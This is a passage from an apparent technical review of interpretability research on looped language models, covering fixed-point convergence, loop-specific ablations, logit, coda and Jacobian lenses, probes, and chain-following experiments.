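| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 on average | yes |

The retrofitted model began as an ordinary Llama, which its developers converted into a loop and trained further.

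Ouro loops its whole stack and receives the prompt only once, as the starting state, so everything it needs from the prompt has to survive in the state. The other three models start the loop from random noise and supply the prompt again in every loop. In Huginn and the retrofitted models, the update is

h_(r+1) = F([h_r, e] W_I)

where e is the output of the layers before the loop, the brackets place the two vectors side by side, and W_I is a learned 2d by d matrix that merges them. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, call the two designs carry loops and re-read loops. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), re-feeding keeps a concept readable throughout Huginn's loops, while Ouro loses it at each loop boundary and computes it again.

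*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) changed an Ouro-style model step by step into a Huginn-style model. Adding separate first and last layers gave the clearest improvement, especially in mathematical reasoning.

### One head in several virtual layers

Ouro 1.4B runs its 24 layers four times, which gives 96 virtual layers, and each attention head acts in four of them. Editing a head's weights therefore changes the head in every loop. Patching its activation in one loop directly changes its output only in that loop, though later loops receive the altered state.

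These interventions can give opposite results. Suppose a model with two loops processes "Rome is in", and one head copies the country from "Rome" to the last position unless the country is already there. The head can do this with fixed weights because its attention depends on the current state.

| Loops without the head | Head adds in loop 1 | Head adds in loop 2 | Total added to the logit of "Italy" |
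|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| loop 1 | – | 3 | 3 |
| loop 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| both | – | – | 0 |

Ablating the head's activation in only one of the two loops has no effect, which suggests that the head is unimportant, but deleting its weights removes it from both loops and shows that the prediction depends on it. Conversely, if a head adds 3 to a logit in one loop and subtracts 3 in the next, deleting its weights leaves the logit unchanged, but ablating either activation changes it by 3. Later layers can also compensate for an ablation in an ordinary model, but in a looped model the compensating component may be the same head in a later loop.

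Studies of looped models therefore need to specify which loops they changed. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) count each application of a head separately, rank the applications by a score, and replace the outputs of the highest-ranked ones with averages. This removes a head completely only if all its applications are replaced. Otherwise, the remaining applications can compensate.

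*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) patches the attention of 16 heads only in loop 4. One of its controls inserts attention patterns from loop 2 into loop 4, which tests whether the effect depends on the loop as well as on the head.

### When the block reaches a fixed point

If a loop returns the state it received, that state is a fixed point, and further loops change nothing. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, prove that each layer inside the block then has its own fixed point. For example, take a block of two layers whose state is a single number x:

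B₁(x) = x/2 + 3

B₂(x) = x/2

If the state starts at 10, it is 8 after the first layer and 4 after the second. These values become 5 and 2.5 in the second loop and 4.25 and 2.125 in the third, and they approach 4 and 2. Near that limit, a researcher who reads the virtual layers in order sees the state keep alternating between 4 and 2, even though almost nothing changes from one loop to the next. To see that the model has settled, they have to compare each layer's output across loops.

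The general proof starts with the first layer, B₁. Suppose the whole block returns X when given X, and let Y = B₁(X). The remaining layers turn Y back into X, and B₁ then turns X into Y again, so the state after the first layer is the same in every loop. The same reasoning applies to each later layer.

Attention patterns must then settle as well. A head computes its pattern P from its input X and the product W_Q W_K^T of its query and key matrices, which stay the same in every loop. Blayney and colleagues derive the bound

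‖P_t − P_(t−1)‖ ≤ (bκ / √d_h) ‖X_t − X_(t−1)‖

where t counts loops, b is an upper limit on the size of X, κ is the size of W_Q W_K^T, and d_h is the width of the head. If X stops changing, the right side goes to zero. In an ordinary model, the next layer has different matrices, so its pattern can differ even if the state barely changes. The constant can be large, so the bound doesn't show how quickly a pattern settles. In Huginn, *Looped Latent Attention* (2026) finds that the keys and values both converge over 32 loops, the values more slowly.

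Convergence also affects ablations. Suppose one head contributes 1 of the 3 that B₁ adds in the example. Deleting its weights, which removes it from every loop, lowers the final state from 2 to 1.33. Ablating it only in the first loop lowers the state by 0.5 at the end of that loop, by 0.125 one loop later, by 0.03 after that, and by practically zero after ten loops. Ablating it only in the last loop still lowers the final state by 0.5. In a model that converges, ablating an important head only in an early loop can therefore have almost no effect on the final state.

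### Three models converge and Ouro drifts

Blayney and colleagues ran the four models in the table for 128 loops on 256 math word problems. They measured how far each layer's state was from its state in the last loop. Huginn, retrofitted Llama and Parcae converged quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. Some states in Huginn circle instead of settling, but without a system prompt, Blayney and colleagues classified only about 0.02% of tokens as not reaching a fixed point.

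Ouro was trained with four loops, so its drift over 128 loops is weak evidence of how it behaves in normal use. Over the first eight loops, each layer's attention pattern stayed similar from loop to loop. Olszowiec and colleagues stopped at six loops and counted a token as settled if the last changes in its state were less than a quarter as large as the first. By this measure, 93–96% of tokens settled in Ouro 2.6B, but only 10–19% in Ouro 1.4B. In the three models with re-fed input, 98–100% settled.

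A model's state can take smaller and smaller steps without approaching a fixed point. For example, steps of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink toward zero, but their sum grows without limit. Blayney and colleagues found that Ouro 1.4B's steps also kept shrinking while its state drifted.

Olszowiec and colleagues also tested whether heads keep their roles across loops. They described each head in the last layer of the loop with eight statistics about where it attends, then divided its change across loops by the typical difference between heads. A ratio of 0 means that the head's role is fixed, and a ratio of 1 means that the head changes across loops as much as heads typically differ from each other. The ratios ranged from 0.02 in a retrofitted OLMo to 0.44 in Ouro 1.4B. Heads therefore kept recognizable attention roles in all eight models, although these statistics don't measure what information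 the heads copied.

### What re-feeding and normalization contribute

Blayney and colleagues explain the effect of re-feeding by splitting the update into three parts:

h_(r+1) = h_r A + e C + N(h_r, e)

The matrix A determines how much of the old state passes straight through, C determines how much of the re-fed input does, and N is everything the layers add. Without re-feeding, A is the identity matrix, because each layer adds to the stream without shrinking its existing contents. With re-feeding, A is the part of W_I that multiplies the old state. The spectral radius of A, which is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, gives the long-run factor by which A scales a vector in each loop. If the spectral radius is below 1, the direct contribution of an old state fades over repeated loops.

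Under Xavier initialization, a standard way to set starting weights, the radius begins at about 0.82 for a wide model. Blayney and colleagues measured these values after training:

| Model | Spectral radius of A |
|---|---|
| Huginn | 0.24 |
| Retrofitted TinyLlama | 0.45 |
| Retrofitted Llama | 0.48 |
| Retrofitted OLMo 2 | 0.52 |

At 0.48, only about 3% of an old state's direct contribution remains after five loops. But this calculation ignores N, which can also move the state towards or away from a fixed point. The two-layer example converges without re-feeding because each layer subtracts half of the state. The equation doesn't strictly apply to Huginn, which normalizes the residual stream itself.

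Re-feeding can stabilize a loop before any training. Blayney and colleagues looped untrained 12-layer models, using several arrangements of normalization and five seeds for each. None of the models was stable without re-feeding, but most were stable with it, except those with Ouro's arrangement.

A looped pre-norm model can look stable when it isn't, because each layer normalizes its input but not the residual stream, which can keep growing. Once a state has a length of 100, adding a vector of length 1 turns it by less than a degree. The cosine similarity between successive loops then approaches 1 even though the state keeps changing. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that the state's direction settled while its length kept growing in a trained model that ran for more loops than in training. A test for convergence should therefore measure length as well as direction.

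Blayney and colleagues also trained small Parcae models in which a single number ρ replaced A. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, and perplexity rose when the model ran for more than 16 loops, the maximum in training. With ρ = 0.25, both remained stable. This is the most direct evidence that the linear part matters in trained models, since little else differed. *Parcae* (2026) itself limits the corresponding parameters to stop the state from exploding.

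Growth isn't always harmful, though. In *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) removed the normalization that Ouro 2.6B applies to its state between loops. With four loops, the model's accuracy at evaluating logical circuits fell from 64% to zero. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was no longer producing valid answers. Yet the state never grew to more than about twice the length it had after one loop.

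They then trained models with 19 million parameters from scratch, with and without this normalization, using four loops and 16 seeds for each version. On the same kind of task, the results were:

| Loops at test time | Accuracy with normalization | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.3% | 99.9% |
| 32 | 58.4% | 93.2% |

The models without normalization did better even though their states grew almost fivefold. Ouro apparently needs the normalization because its other weights were trained with it, not because every loop needs it. Viakhirev and colleagues suggest that the growing state makes each new update relatively smaller, which lets the loop settle, but they did not measure the updates. Their synthetic tasks also differ from the text that Blayney and colleagues used, so it is unclear when growth helps or hurts.

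Training affects convergence too. Ouro 1.4B and its reasoning-tuned version have the same architecture, but Olszowiec and colleagues found that 40–62% of tokens settled in the tuned version, compared with 10–19% in the original.

### The stages of an ordinary model recur in each loop

Layers in ordinary transformers tend to have different roles at different depths. Early layers often mix information between tokens, middle layers build representations that are useful for classification, and late layers refine the next-token prediction. Blayney and colleagues measured the first of these roles with a mixing score, the average over positions i of

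(entropy of the attention weights at position i) / log i

The score is 0 if each position attends to a single token and 1 if it attends equally to all available tokens. Splitting attention evenly between two of four tokens gives log 2 / log 4, or 0.5.

They plotted the score against depth separately for each loop, including any layers before and after it, and compared the result with an ordinary model:

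| Looped model | Ordinary model | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | Parcae of the same size, trained with one loop | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.47 |
| Huginn | Llama 3.2 1B | −0.24 |

The two highest correlations overstate how much the loop itself repeats, because two thirds of the layers in Parcae's profile and 8 of 14 in retrofitted Llama's are outside the loop. Retrofitted Llama also inherited its stages from the model it is compared with. Its outer layers handle the first and last stages, and its loop repeats the middle ones.

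Ouro has no outer layers, so it repeats the full sequence. Its correlation is lower, but it learned this organization from scratch, and the comparison model comes from another family. Ouro 2.6B goes through the sequence twice per loop, probably because its developers built it by duplicating the 24 layers of the smaller model.

Blayney and colleagues found repeated stages in Ouro, which is trained with a loss after every loop, and also in small models trained with a loss only after the last loop. Sharing layers and ordinary next-token training can therefore produce these stages without a loss after every loop. When the researchers ran Ouro well beyond four loops, its stages drifted, while those of retrofitted Llama stayed the same.

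Blayney and colleagues attribute Huginn's different pattern to normalization. In many ordinary models, a few entries of the state become far larger than the rest, and many heads then direct most of their attention to the first token. Huginn normalizes the whole stream after every attention and feedforward block, which prevents such large entries. To test this, Blayney and colleagues zeroed the output of the feedforward block that creates these entries in retrofitted Llama. The retrofitted model's stages then no longer resembled those of the ordinary model. This supports their explanation, but zeroing the block also removes anything else it contributes. Training Huginn with a different normalization would be a more conclusive test.

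### Do later layers matter more in looped models?

In ordinary transformers, later layers often have little effect on the output. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether looping changes this and compares looping with depth growth, which starts with a shallow model and repeatedly copies middle layers during training. The copies begin with identical weights but then train independently, so a grown model has the repeated structure of a looped model without permanently sharing weights.

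All the models were based on the same 1.7-billion-parameter design and trained on about 400 billion tokens. The "reasoning" column gives average accuracy on simple tasks such as copying words and tracking the values of variables.

| Model | Different layers | Layers executed | Loss | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 24 | 1.96 | 34.6% |
| Grown | 24 | 24 | 1.96 | 48.0% |
| 4 layers looped 6 times | 4 | 24 | 2.12 | 33.8% |
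| 4 layers looped 4 times, with 4 before and 4 after | 12 | 24 | 2.05 | 39.9% |
| Ordinary, shallow | 12 | 12 | 2.01 | 35.4% |

For the four models that execute 24 layers, Kapl and colleagues calculated a depth score:

Σ ℓ c_ℓ / Σ c_ℓ

Here c_ℓ is the largest change in the output probabilities caused by intervening on layer ℓ, averaged over examples. With layers numbered from 1, the score would be 12.5 if all 24 layers mattered equally, and 10.5 if each layer in the first half mattered twice as much as each in the second. The grown model and both looped models scored higher than the ordinary one, so their outputs depended more on later layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) had already found this for grown models.

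A higher depth score doesn't mean the extra computation is worthwhile. The model with four looped layers depended more on its later layers than the ordinary 24-layer model did, but it had a higher loss and no advantage in reasoning. The ordinary 12-layer model also had a lower loss than the looped model with 12 different layers, even though it used half as many layer executions.

Permanent sharing isn't necessary for the higher score either, since the grown model also scores higher. Nor is it necessary for a repeating pattern in the attention blocks, whose output size relative to the residual stream followed a four-layer cycle in the grown model and both looped models. Reusing the same weights makes such a cycle likely in a looped model, but the grown model kept it even though its layers were free to diverge.

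Reordering the layers by swapping a single one in the middle damaged the fully looped model much more than the others. The looped model with separate first and last layers was about as robust as the ordinary and grown models, so the fragility comes from looping the entire stack rather than from weight sharing itself.

The later study by Kapl and colleagues, at 3 billion parameters, shows that copying can leave a lasting pattern. They looked for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. Of the grown model's 12 strongest induction heads, 10 descended from two heads in the original four-layer model. In the looped model, strong induction heads appeared at the same places in both passes through the shared block, while the ordinary model had no comparable repetition.

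## Decoding the loops of a looped model

A lens applied halfway through an ordinary model decodes a state that the output layer never received in training. Looped models seem to avoid this problem because every loop ends at the point from which the model produces its output. But whether their states are easier to read depends mostly on how developers train them.

### Same exit, different training

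In Ouro, only the final normalization and the unembedding come after the loop, so the prediction after loop r is

logits_r = Norm(h_r) W_U

for every r. Olszowiec and colleagues argue that reading a looped model at the end of a loop therefore "needs no approximation", unlike the logit lens in an ordinary model.

Even if every loop ends at the same place, the output layer may not be able to decode the state from an early loop. If a model always ran four loops and its training loss covered only the last prediction, its output layer would never receive a state from loop 1. That state would have to be a good input for loop 2, but it wouldn't have to use the same coordinates as the states the output layer was trained on. Ouro's training avoided this problem by applying the loss after every loop. Huginn's training varied the number of loops, so its final layers received states from many different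 loops.

Wenlong Wang and Fergal Reid measured the effect in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. In Ouro 2.6B, which runs 48 layers four times, the logit lens's prediction differed from the final one by 1.7 nats at the end of loop 1, 0.5 at the end of loop 2 and 0.1 at the end of loop 3, but by 0.8 one layer before the end of loop 4. The state at the end of loop 3, 48 layers from the output, was thus easier to decode than the state one layer from the output, because training had made only the loop ends readable.

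The same study compared how much probability the logit lens gives to the token the model produces next. The average was 0.61 to 0.65 at the ends of Ouro's loops, 0.02 to 0.045 inside Huginn's loop, and about 0.003 in the middle of Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model with 64 layers. Huginn's states are somewhat more readable than the ordinary model's but much less readable than Ouro's. The models also differ in size and training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of looping.

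In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) give more controlled evidence that the loss matters. They trained small looped models on modular arithmetic, weighting the loss after each loop either by a fixed amount or by the output of a learned gate that decides when to stop. In models trained with fixed weights, simple measures such as the model's confidence often identified a good stopping point at least as well as the learned gates did. By fitting new gates to finished models, they traced the learned gates' shortcomings mainly to the states produced by training the model and gate together.

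Exact readings of each loop allowed Olszowiec and colleagues to measure when the top prediction for each answer token stopped changing. In the four Ouro models, Parcae and a retrofitted OLMo, 76–89% of tokens had their final prediction after one loop. In Huginn, only 33% did, and reaching 90% took 8 to 11 of its 16 loops. Later loops can also make predictions worse. The two reasoning-tuned Ouro models predicted the prompt text best after one or two loops on most datasets, and their loss was 5% and 22% higher after the last loop than after the first.

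### Two decoders, opposite results

Huginn has two more layers after its loop, called the coda, so there are two ways to decode its states. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, compared them. The logit lens skips the coda, while their coda lens passes the state through it first:

CodaLens(h) = Norm(C(Norm(h))) W_U

where C stands for the two coda layers. Huginn ran 16 loops, or 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 virtual layers. The model had to answer questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

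For 100 questions, Lu and colleagues checked how many of the five most likely decoded tokens could begin a whole number. They call the four layers in the loop R1 to R4.

| Layer | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | a large share | almost none |
| R4 | almost none | nearly all |

At R3, the logit lens again gave mostly numbers. In one example, it decoded the state after R4 as "inc", "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens decoded the same state as "6", "5" and "1".

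The coda lens should work at R4, the only layer in the loop whose output the coda receives in training, and it makes sense that it fails at R1 and R2. Decoding at R4 with the coda lens gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped after that loop. It is less clear why the logit lens works at R1 to R3, where it skips even more layers than at R4. Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 needs an unusual representation because its output goes both to the coda and to the next loop.

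Wang and Reid used the logit lens and found that the probability of the next token peaked at the last layer of each loop, where Lu and colleagues got unrelated words. Wang and Reid averaged over eight chat prompts and their completions, whereas Lu and colleagues decoded only the position just before an arithmetic answer. That could explain the disagreement, but nobody has tested both kinds of text with the same code.

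Lu and colleagues also looked for signs that Huginn works in steps. To calculate 2 × 3 + 1, it might first find 6 and then 7, so 6 should become likely in an earlier loop than 7. They tested this on 67 questions that the model answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. They used the logit lens at R3 and the coda lens at R4, where each worked best. Both digits rose quickly in the first few loops, with the final result ahead. Around loop 6, the intermediate result overtook it in most examples. They suggest that the model might be re-evaluating the final result in light of the intermediate one, but they did not test this.

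The early lead of the final result is weak evidence against step-by-step calculation. A lens can detect the intermediate result only if the model represents it much as it would represent a prediction of "6", and "6" is not the correct prediction here. Patching the state between questions with different intermediate results would be a better test. The model's performance suggests that its loops are a poor substitute for written reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose only from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32, and loops beyond that didn't help. With written reasoning, accuracy was at least 24.9%.

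### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, takes its map from the model's own derivatives instead of training one. Let h_v be the state after virtual layer v and h_t a later state, the target. The lens uses the matrix

J_v = average over prompts of ∂h_t / ∂h_v

which describes how a small change in each entry of h_v changes each entry of h_t. It then decodes

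JacobianLens(h_v) = Norm(h_v J_vᵀ) W_U

The logit lens is the special case of this method in which J_v is the identity matrix. Because the method averages over prompts, it can miss effects that differ in sign. If a small change in some direction raises an entry of h_t by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the others, the average is zero even though the change has an effect on every prompt. The method also can't detect information that is present but doesn't affect the target.

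Wang and Reid fitted the lens on 1,000 text passages for Ouro 2.6B, Huginn and Qwen3.6-27B. When the target was the final state, the lens decoded most of Ouro's first three loops as punctuation. They then fitted a separate lens for each loop, with the end of that loop as its target, and these lenses decoded words relevant to the prompt. For "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", they decoded "boots" and "shoe" in the middle layers of loop 1 and "Italy" from loop 2 onwards. The early loops therefore did contain relevant content, which the lens targeting the final state had failed to decode.

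The map from loop 2 to loop 3 lost "Italy" even though both loops contained it, while a map over a similar number of layers in Qwen preserved it. Wang and Reid conclude that Ouro turns its results into a prediction at the end of each loop and has to encode them again in the next. When the prompt isn't fed in again, loop 3 can recover "Italy" only from the states at the end of loop 2, so they go too far in describing the concept as destroyed at the boundary. The average linear map doesn't capture how the next loop recovers it. The test also followed only one concept in one prompt.

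Interventions support the idea that later loops reconstruct their contents. Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another along the lens directions and checked whether the answer changed to match. In Ouro, it did in 38% of trials when they intervened in loops 2, 3 and 4, but in only 21% when they intervened in loop 2 alone. In the failed loop-2 trials, the new answer's median rank fell from 7 at the end of loop 2 to 44 by loop 4.

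In Huginn, each lens worked only in the one or two loops before its target. With the right lens for each loop, the answer "Tokyo" to a question about the country famous for sushi was readable from loop 2 or 3 through loop 16. The model was apparently recomputing the answer throughout rather than storing it. When Wang and Reid replaced the re-fed prompt partway through with one that differed in one word, the final answer changed to fit the new prompt in all 30 tests, even when they made the replacement at loop 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two loops.

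The choice of targets can also create a false trend. When only some loops had lenses, the number of readable concepts in Huginn seemed to increase with depth. Once Wang and Reid added a target at the end of every loop, the count stayed roughly constant after the first few loops and jumped only in the coda.

### Can one lens serve several loops?

Sharing weights could make one fitted lens usable in every loop. Wang and Reid tested this by comparing the matrices of separately fitted lenses. For Huginn, lenses targeting loops 8 and 12 were almost identical when each was the same number of layers from its target, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991. Shifting one lens by a single loop reduced the similarity to 0.43. For Ouro, the average similarity at matching distances was 0.885, compared with 0.555 for random pairs.

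Shared weights alone don't guarantee this agreement, because the derivatives of a nonlinear layer also depend on its input. Huginn's states mostly settle at fixed points, so its later loops apply the same weights to nearly the same states. In Ouro too, the most similar lenses (0.988) came from loops 3 and 4, when the model's predictions had almost stopped changing.

Lenses for the same layer are no longer especially similar if all lenses target the final state. In Ouro, the lenses for two executions of the same layer then had an average similarity of 0.676, slightly below the 0.711 for all pairs of virtual layers. A layer's effect on the final state depends on how much computation remains. A lens can therefore be reused only if it targets the end of its own loop, and this should be checked again in models whose states don't settle.

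### A steady prediction from a growing state

Lens readings can stop changing before the state has settled. As the previous section described, a state can keep growing while its direction hardly changes. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (Sharma and Vu, 2026) explains why training can fail to prevent this growth, even with a loss after every loop.

RMSNorm removes a state's length before the output layer reads it. For any positive number α, Norm(αh) = Norm(h) apart from a tiny constant in the formula, so stretching h doesn't change the loss L at that loop. The gradient therefore has no component along h:

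∇L · h = 0

But the loop still carries the length forward. In a model that normalizes only the input to each layer, the update is

h_(r+1) = h_r + B(Norm(h_r))

where B is what the layers add. The size of B doesn't depend on the length of h, so a long state can keep growing at the same rate while each loop turns it less. Losses in later loops can still respond to the length indirectly, but this signal also weakens as the state grows. Sharma and Vu call the mismatch a readout blind spot.

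They trained looped models with 44 million and 129 million parameters on Wikipedia text, using three seeds. The models used four loops with no normalization between them. Some output layers read a normalized state and others read the raw state. The table gives the average length of the final state and the perplexity.

| Loss | Output layer reads | 44M: length | 44M: perplexity | 129M: length | 129M: perplexity |
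|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last loop | normalized state | 5,674 | 5.40 | 5,997 | 4.88 |
| Last loop | raw state | 15 | 5.30 | 24 | 4.92 |
| Every loop | normalized state | 39,207 | 6.04 | 56,051 | 5.35 |
| Every loop | raw state | 44 | 5.38 | 77 | 4.92 |
| Every loop, plus penalty on length | normalized state | 17 | 5.44 | 22 | 4.91 |

Adding a loss after every loop increased the growth of the states when the output layer read a normalized state. The penalty is the most informative control because it kept the states' norms small without changing the output layer, whereas reading the raw state also changes the size of the logits, which could have its own effects.

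In these models, the logit lens at the end of a loop is the same calculation as the model's output after that loop, so measuring perplexity at different loop counts also tests the lens. In a separate evaluation of the 44M models with a loss after every loop, perplexity with normalized outputs was 5.58 after one loop and 5.59 after four. With the length penalty, it fell from 5.22 to 5.00. A researcher using the logit lens on the model with normalized outputs would see a prediction that had settled after one loop, while the state was growing to a length in the tens of thousands.

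The extra length carried almost no useful information. When Sharma and Vu reset each state to its length after the first loop, the loss of the normalized models rose by at most 0.0005 nats. The damage came from the later loops losing their ability to change the state's direction.

Released models are less exposed to this problem if they normalize the state between loops, as Ouro does. Scaling the final state of Ouro 1.4B by factors from 0.1 to 10 left its loss essentially unchanged, so its output layer is also insensitive to the state's length, but normalization prevents length from building up from loop to loop. For other looped models, reporting the state's length alongside any lens result would help. A tuned lens doesn't fully replace that measurement. Its offset is added before normalization, so the offset has less effect as the state grows. This can change the reading slightly, but the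 reading still doesn't measure length directly.

### Moving a probe from one loop to another

A probe can test whether a property keeps the same direction across loops. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained linear probes on a version of Ouro 2.6B to rank finished answers to the same question by quality. With h_A and h_B as the states for two answers, averaged over their tokens, the score is

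s(A, B) = w · (h_A − h_B)

A positive score means the probe ranks A higher. Choosing at random would find one of the best answers 28% of the time. At layer 8, a probe trained and tested on the same loop found one 40% of the time in loop 1, 56% in loop 2 and 63% in loop 3.

Moving the probes gave an asymmetric result:

| Trained on | Tested on | Change compared with a probe trained on the tested loop |
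|---|---|---|
| Loop 1 | Loop 4 | 11 to 21 points lower |
| Loop 2 or 3 | Loop 4 | within 2 points |
| Loop 4 | Loop 1, layer 8 | 4.5 points lower |
| Loop 4 | Loop 1, layer 16 | 2.1 points lower |
| Loop 4 | Loop 1, layer 24 | 0.9 points higher |

The probe from loop 4 does about as well in loop 1 as a probe trained on loop 1, except for a small loss at layer 8. It should have failed there if loop 1 used a different direction, which the first row alone would suggest. Kirin's explanation is that both loops use much the same direction but the signal is weak in loop 1. A probe trained on loop 1 therefore estimates the direction poorly, and the error hurts performance more in loop 4, where a good probe could do much better.

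However, matching the loop-1 probe is weak evidence of a shared direction. Kirin's probes trained on shuffled labels scored 33–42%, which is above chance for unclear reasons, and at layer 8 in loop 1 the real probe beat its shuffled control by only 6 points. Kirin also notes that differences in the scale or spread of the states could produce the same asymmetry. The evidence for a shared direction is therefore much stronger for loops 2 to 4, where moving a probe between these loops in either direction made no measurable difference.

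Three other Ouro models showed the same loss when Kirin moved a probe from loop 1 to loop 4, but Kirin did not test the reverse direction on them. In Huginn, probe accuracy rose from 33% in loop 1 to 44% in loop 8, and a probe trained on loop 1 scored 9 points lower on loop 8 than one trained on loop 8. Probes also worked on MiniCPM-2B, an ordinary 40-layer model, with 54% accuracy against 63% for Ouro on the same data, so looping isn't needed to make answer quality readable. The accuracy gap between MiniCPM-2B and Ouro could come from any of the other differences between them.

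### Lenses and function-vector heads in matched models

Comparisons between released models can't separate the effects of looping from those of training, so models trained on the same data are more useful. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl and colleagues applied the tuned lens to the ordinary, grown and looped models from the previous section that execute 24 layers. In the later layers of the looped and grown models, the lens's top five tokens overlapped less with the model's final top five than they did in the ordinary model. On a task that required tracking the values of variables, decoded accuracy levelled off at an earlier layer in the ordinary model than in the other two.

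Reusing layers thus made late states less similar to the final prediction in this comparison. This was probably because the predictions were still changing, not because the lens was less accurate, since intervening on later layers also has a larger effect in these models, as the previous section described. The grown model behaved the same way without permanently sharing any weights.

In their later study, Kapl and colleagues compared the three kinds of model in designs of 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. All the models tie their embeddings, so tying can't explain differences between them. Besides lenses, they used function-vector heads, which are attention heads that carry information about a task from the examples in a prompt. To score a head, they shuffle the answers in the examples, insert the head's average output from correct prompts, and measure how much the probability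 of the right answer rises. They warn that a lens shows only how accessible a prediction is at a given layer, whereas this score measures a causal effect.

In the 3B looped model, which runs its middle eight layers twice, strong function-vector heads reappeared at intervals matching the length of the block. In all three kinds of model, ablating function-vector heads reduced performance on tasks with examples more than ablating induction heads did. Ablating many induction heads hurt the looped and grown models more than the ordinary one. This is notable for the looped model because any execution of a head left intact could have compensated. But there was only one model of each kind at each size, and the relative importance of function-vector heads varied between sizes, so the results don't show that looping consistently changes their role.

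### Would one sparse dictionary serve every loop?

No published study appears to have trained an SAE on the states of a looped transformer. The closest work is by Wang and Reid, who used the Jacobian lens to approximate each state as a sparse sum of up to 25 token directions with nonnegative coefficients. This method can track concepts across loops, but its directions come from the vocabulary rather than from training on the states, so it can't find features that don't correspond to a single token. In the ordinary Qwen model, these directions explained only 4.3% of the variance.

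Existing results give some reason to expect that a dictionary shared across loops would work for a given layer. Huginn's lenses are nearly identical, so each token has nearly the same lens direction in different loops, and Kirin's probe directions carry over between Ouro's later loops. Ouro's first loop would be harder to include, since its signal is weaker and its layer-8 direction may differ slightly. Combining different layers of the loop would be riskier still, because Huginn's R4 decodes so differently from its neighbours.

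A design used for image generators may also suit looped models. A diffusion model applies one network many times to turn noise into a picture, and *SharedSAE* (2026) uses a single encoder and decoder for all steps and for four parts of the network. It normalizes the activations and adds a learned, step-dependent offset to the encoder, so the latents' thresholds can change between steps while their decoder directions stay fixed.

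Researchers could train one SAE on a layer's states from all loops of a looped language model and a separate SAE on the states from each loop, with the same number of active latents in every SAE. If the shared SAE reconstructs every loop's states about as well as the separate ones do, the loops probably use similar directions. A latent that activates in only one loop may not represent a feature specific to that loop, because a change in the average state or in the states' length could also activate it. Normalizing the states first and giving the encoder a separate offset for each loop would reduce that risk.

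## Whether every loop performs the same step

A block with fixed weights can perform different operations in different loops, because one function can treat different inputs differently. For example, a block could follow one link in a chain when the state contains a certain marker and two links when it doesn't. To find out what each loop does, researchers need to know the correct intermediate results. Ordinary text rarely provides these, so they use small artificial tasks in which every step has a known answer.

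### Following a chain of nodes

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow links between 16 numbered nodes that form a single cycle. The prompt lists the links in random order, then gives a starting node and a number of steps from 1 to 15. With four steps from node 3, for example, the path might be 3 → 11 → 6 → 2 → 9, and the model has to answer 9. Training gives no feedback on the intermediate nodes.

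They compared a block of four layers looped eight times with an ordinary model of 32 separate layers. Both execute 32 layers, but the looped model has 3.2 million parameters and the ordinary one has 25.7 million. A run counted as successful if accuracy reached 80% for every number of steps.

| Training | Looped | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
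| Learning rate 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.001, extra losses at middle layers | – | 2 of 5 |

The second row shows that both models can learn the task, and a difference of one run in five could easily be chance. The looped model works over a wider range of learning rates, which is why the first row alone would suggest that only it can learn the task. It also learned somewhat faster at 0.0003, after 45,000 training steps on average compared with 55,000. On a harder version with 32 nodes, the ordinary model never got past one step in three runs. The looped model managed six steps in one run, but only one and zero in the others.

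The two models differ in more than weight sharing. The looped model also adds a learned vector before each loop to identify it, and some of its weights start at zero. The loop vectors aren't essential, since three of four runs succeeded without them. The zero initialization is harder to rule out. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) uses it specifically to stabilize looped training, and it could help at high learning rates. But it can't be the whole explanation, because a model with 16 layers looped twice had the same initialization and failed in all five runs at a learning rate of 0.001.

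The ordinary model's extra parameters probably didn't cause its failures. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026), Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained models that execute 12 layers to combine lists of permutations, then tested them on lists twice as long as in training. When the layers were equally wide, the model with 12 separate layers scored 26% and the fully shared model scored 21%. When they narrowed the separate layers to match the shared model's parameter count, the score fell to 15%.

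### A staircase and a burst

To see how the successful models worked, Sesodia and colleagues trained linear probes to read each node on the path from the state just before the answer. They counted a node as readable when the probe's accuracy was at least 50 percentage points above that of a probe trained on shuffled labels. For paths of four steps, the nodes first became readable after these layers:

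| Model | First node | Second node | Third node | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, run 1 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Looped, run 2 | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 |
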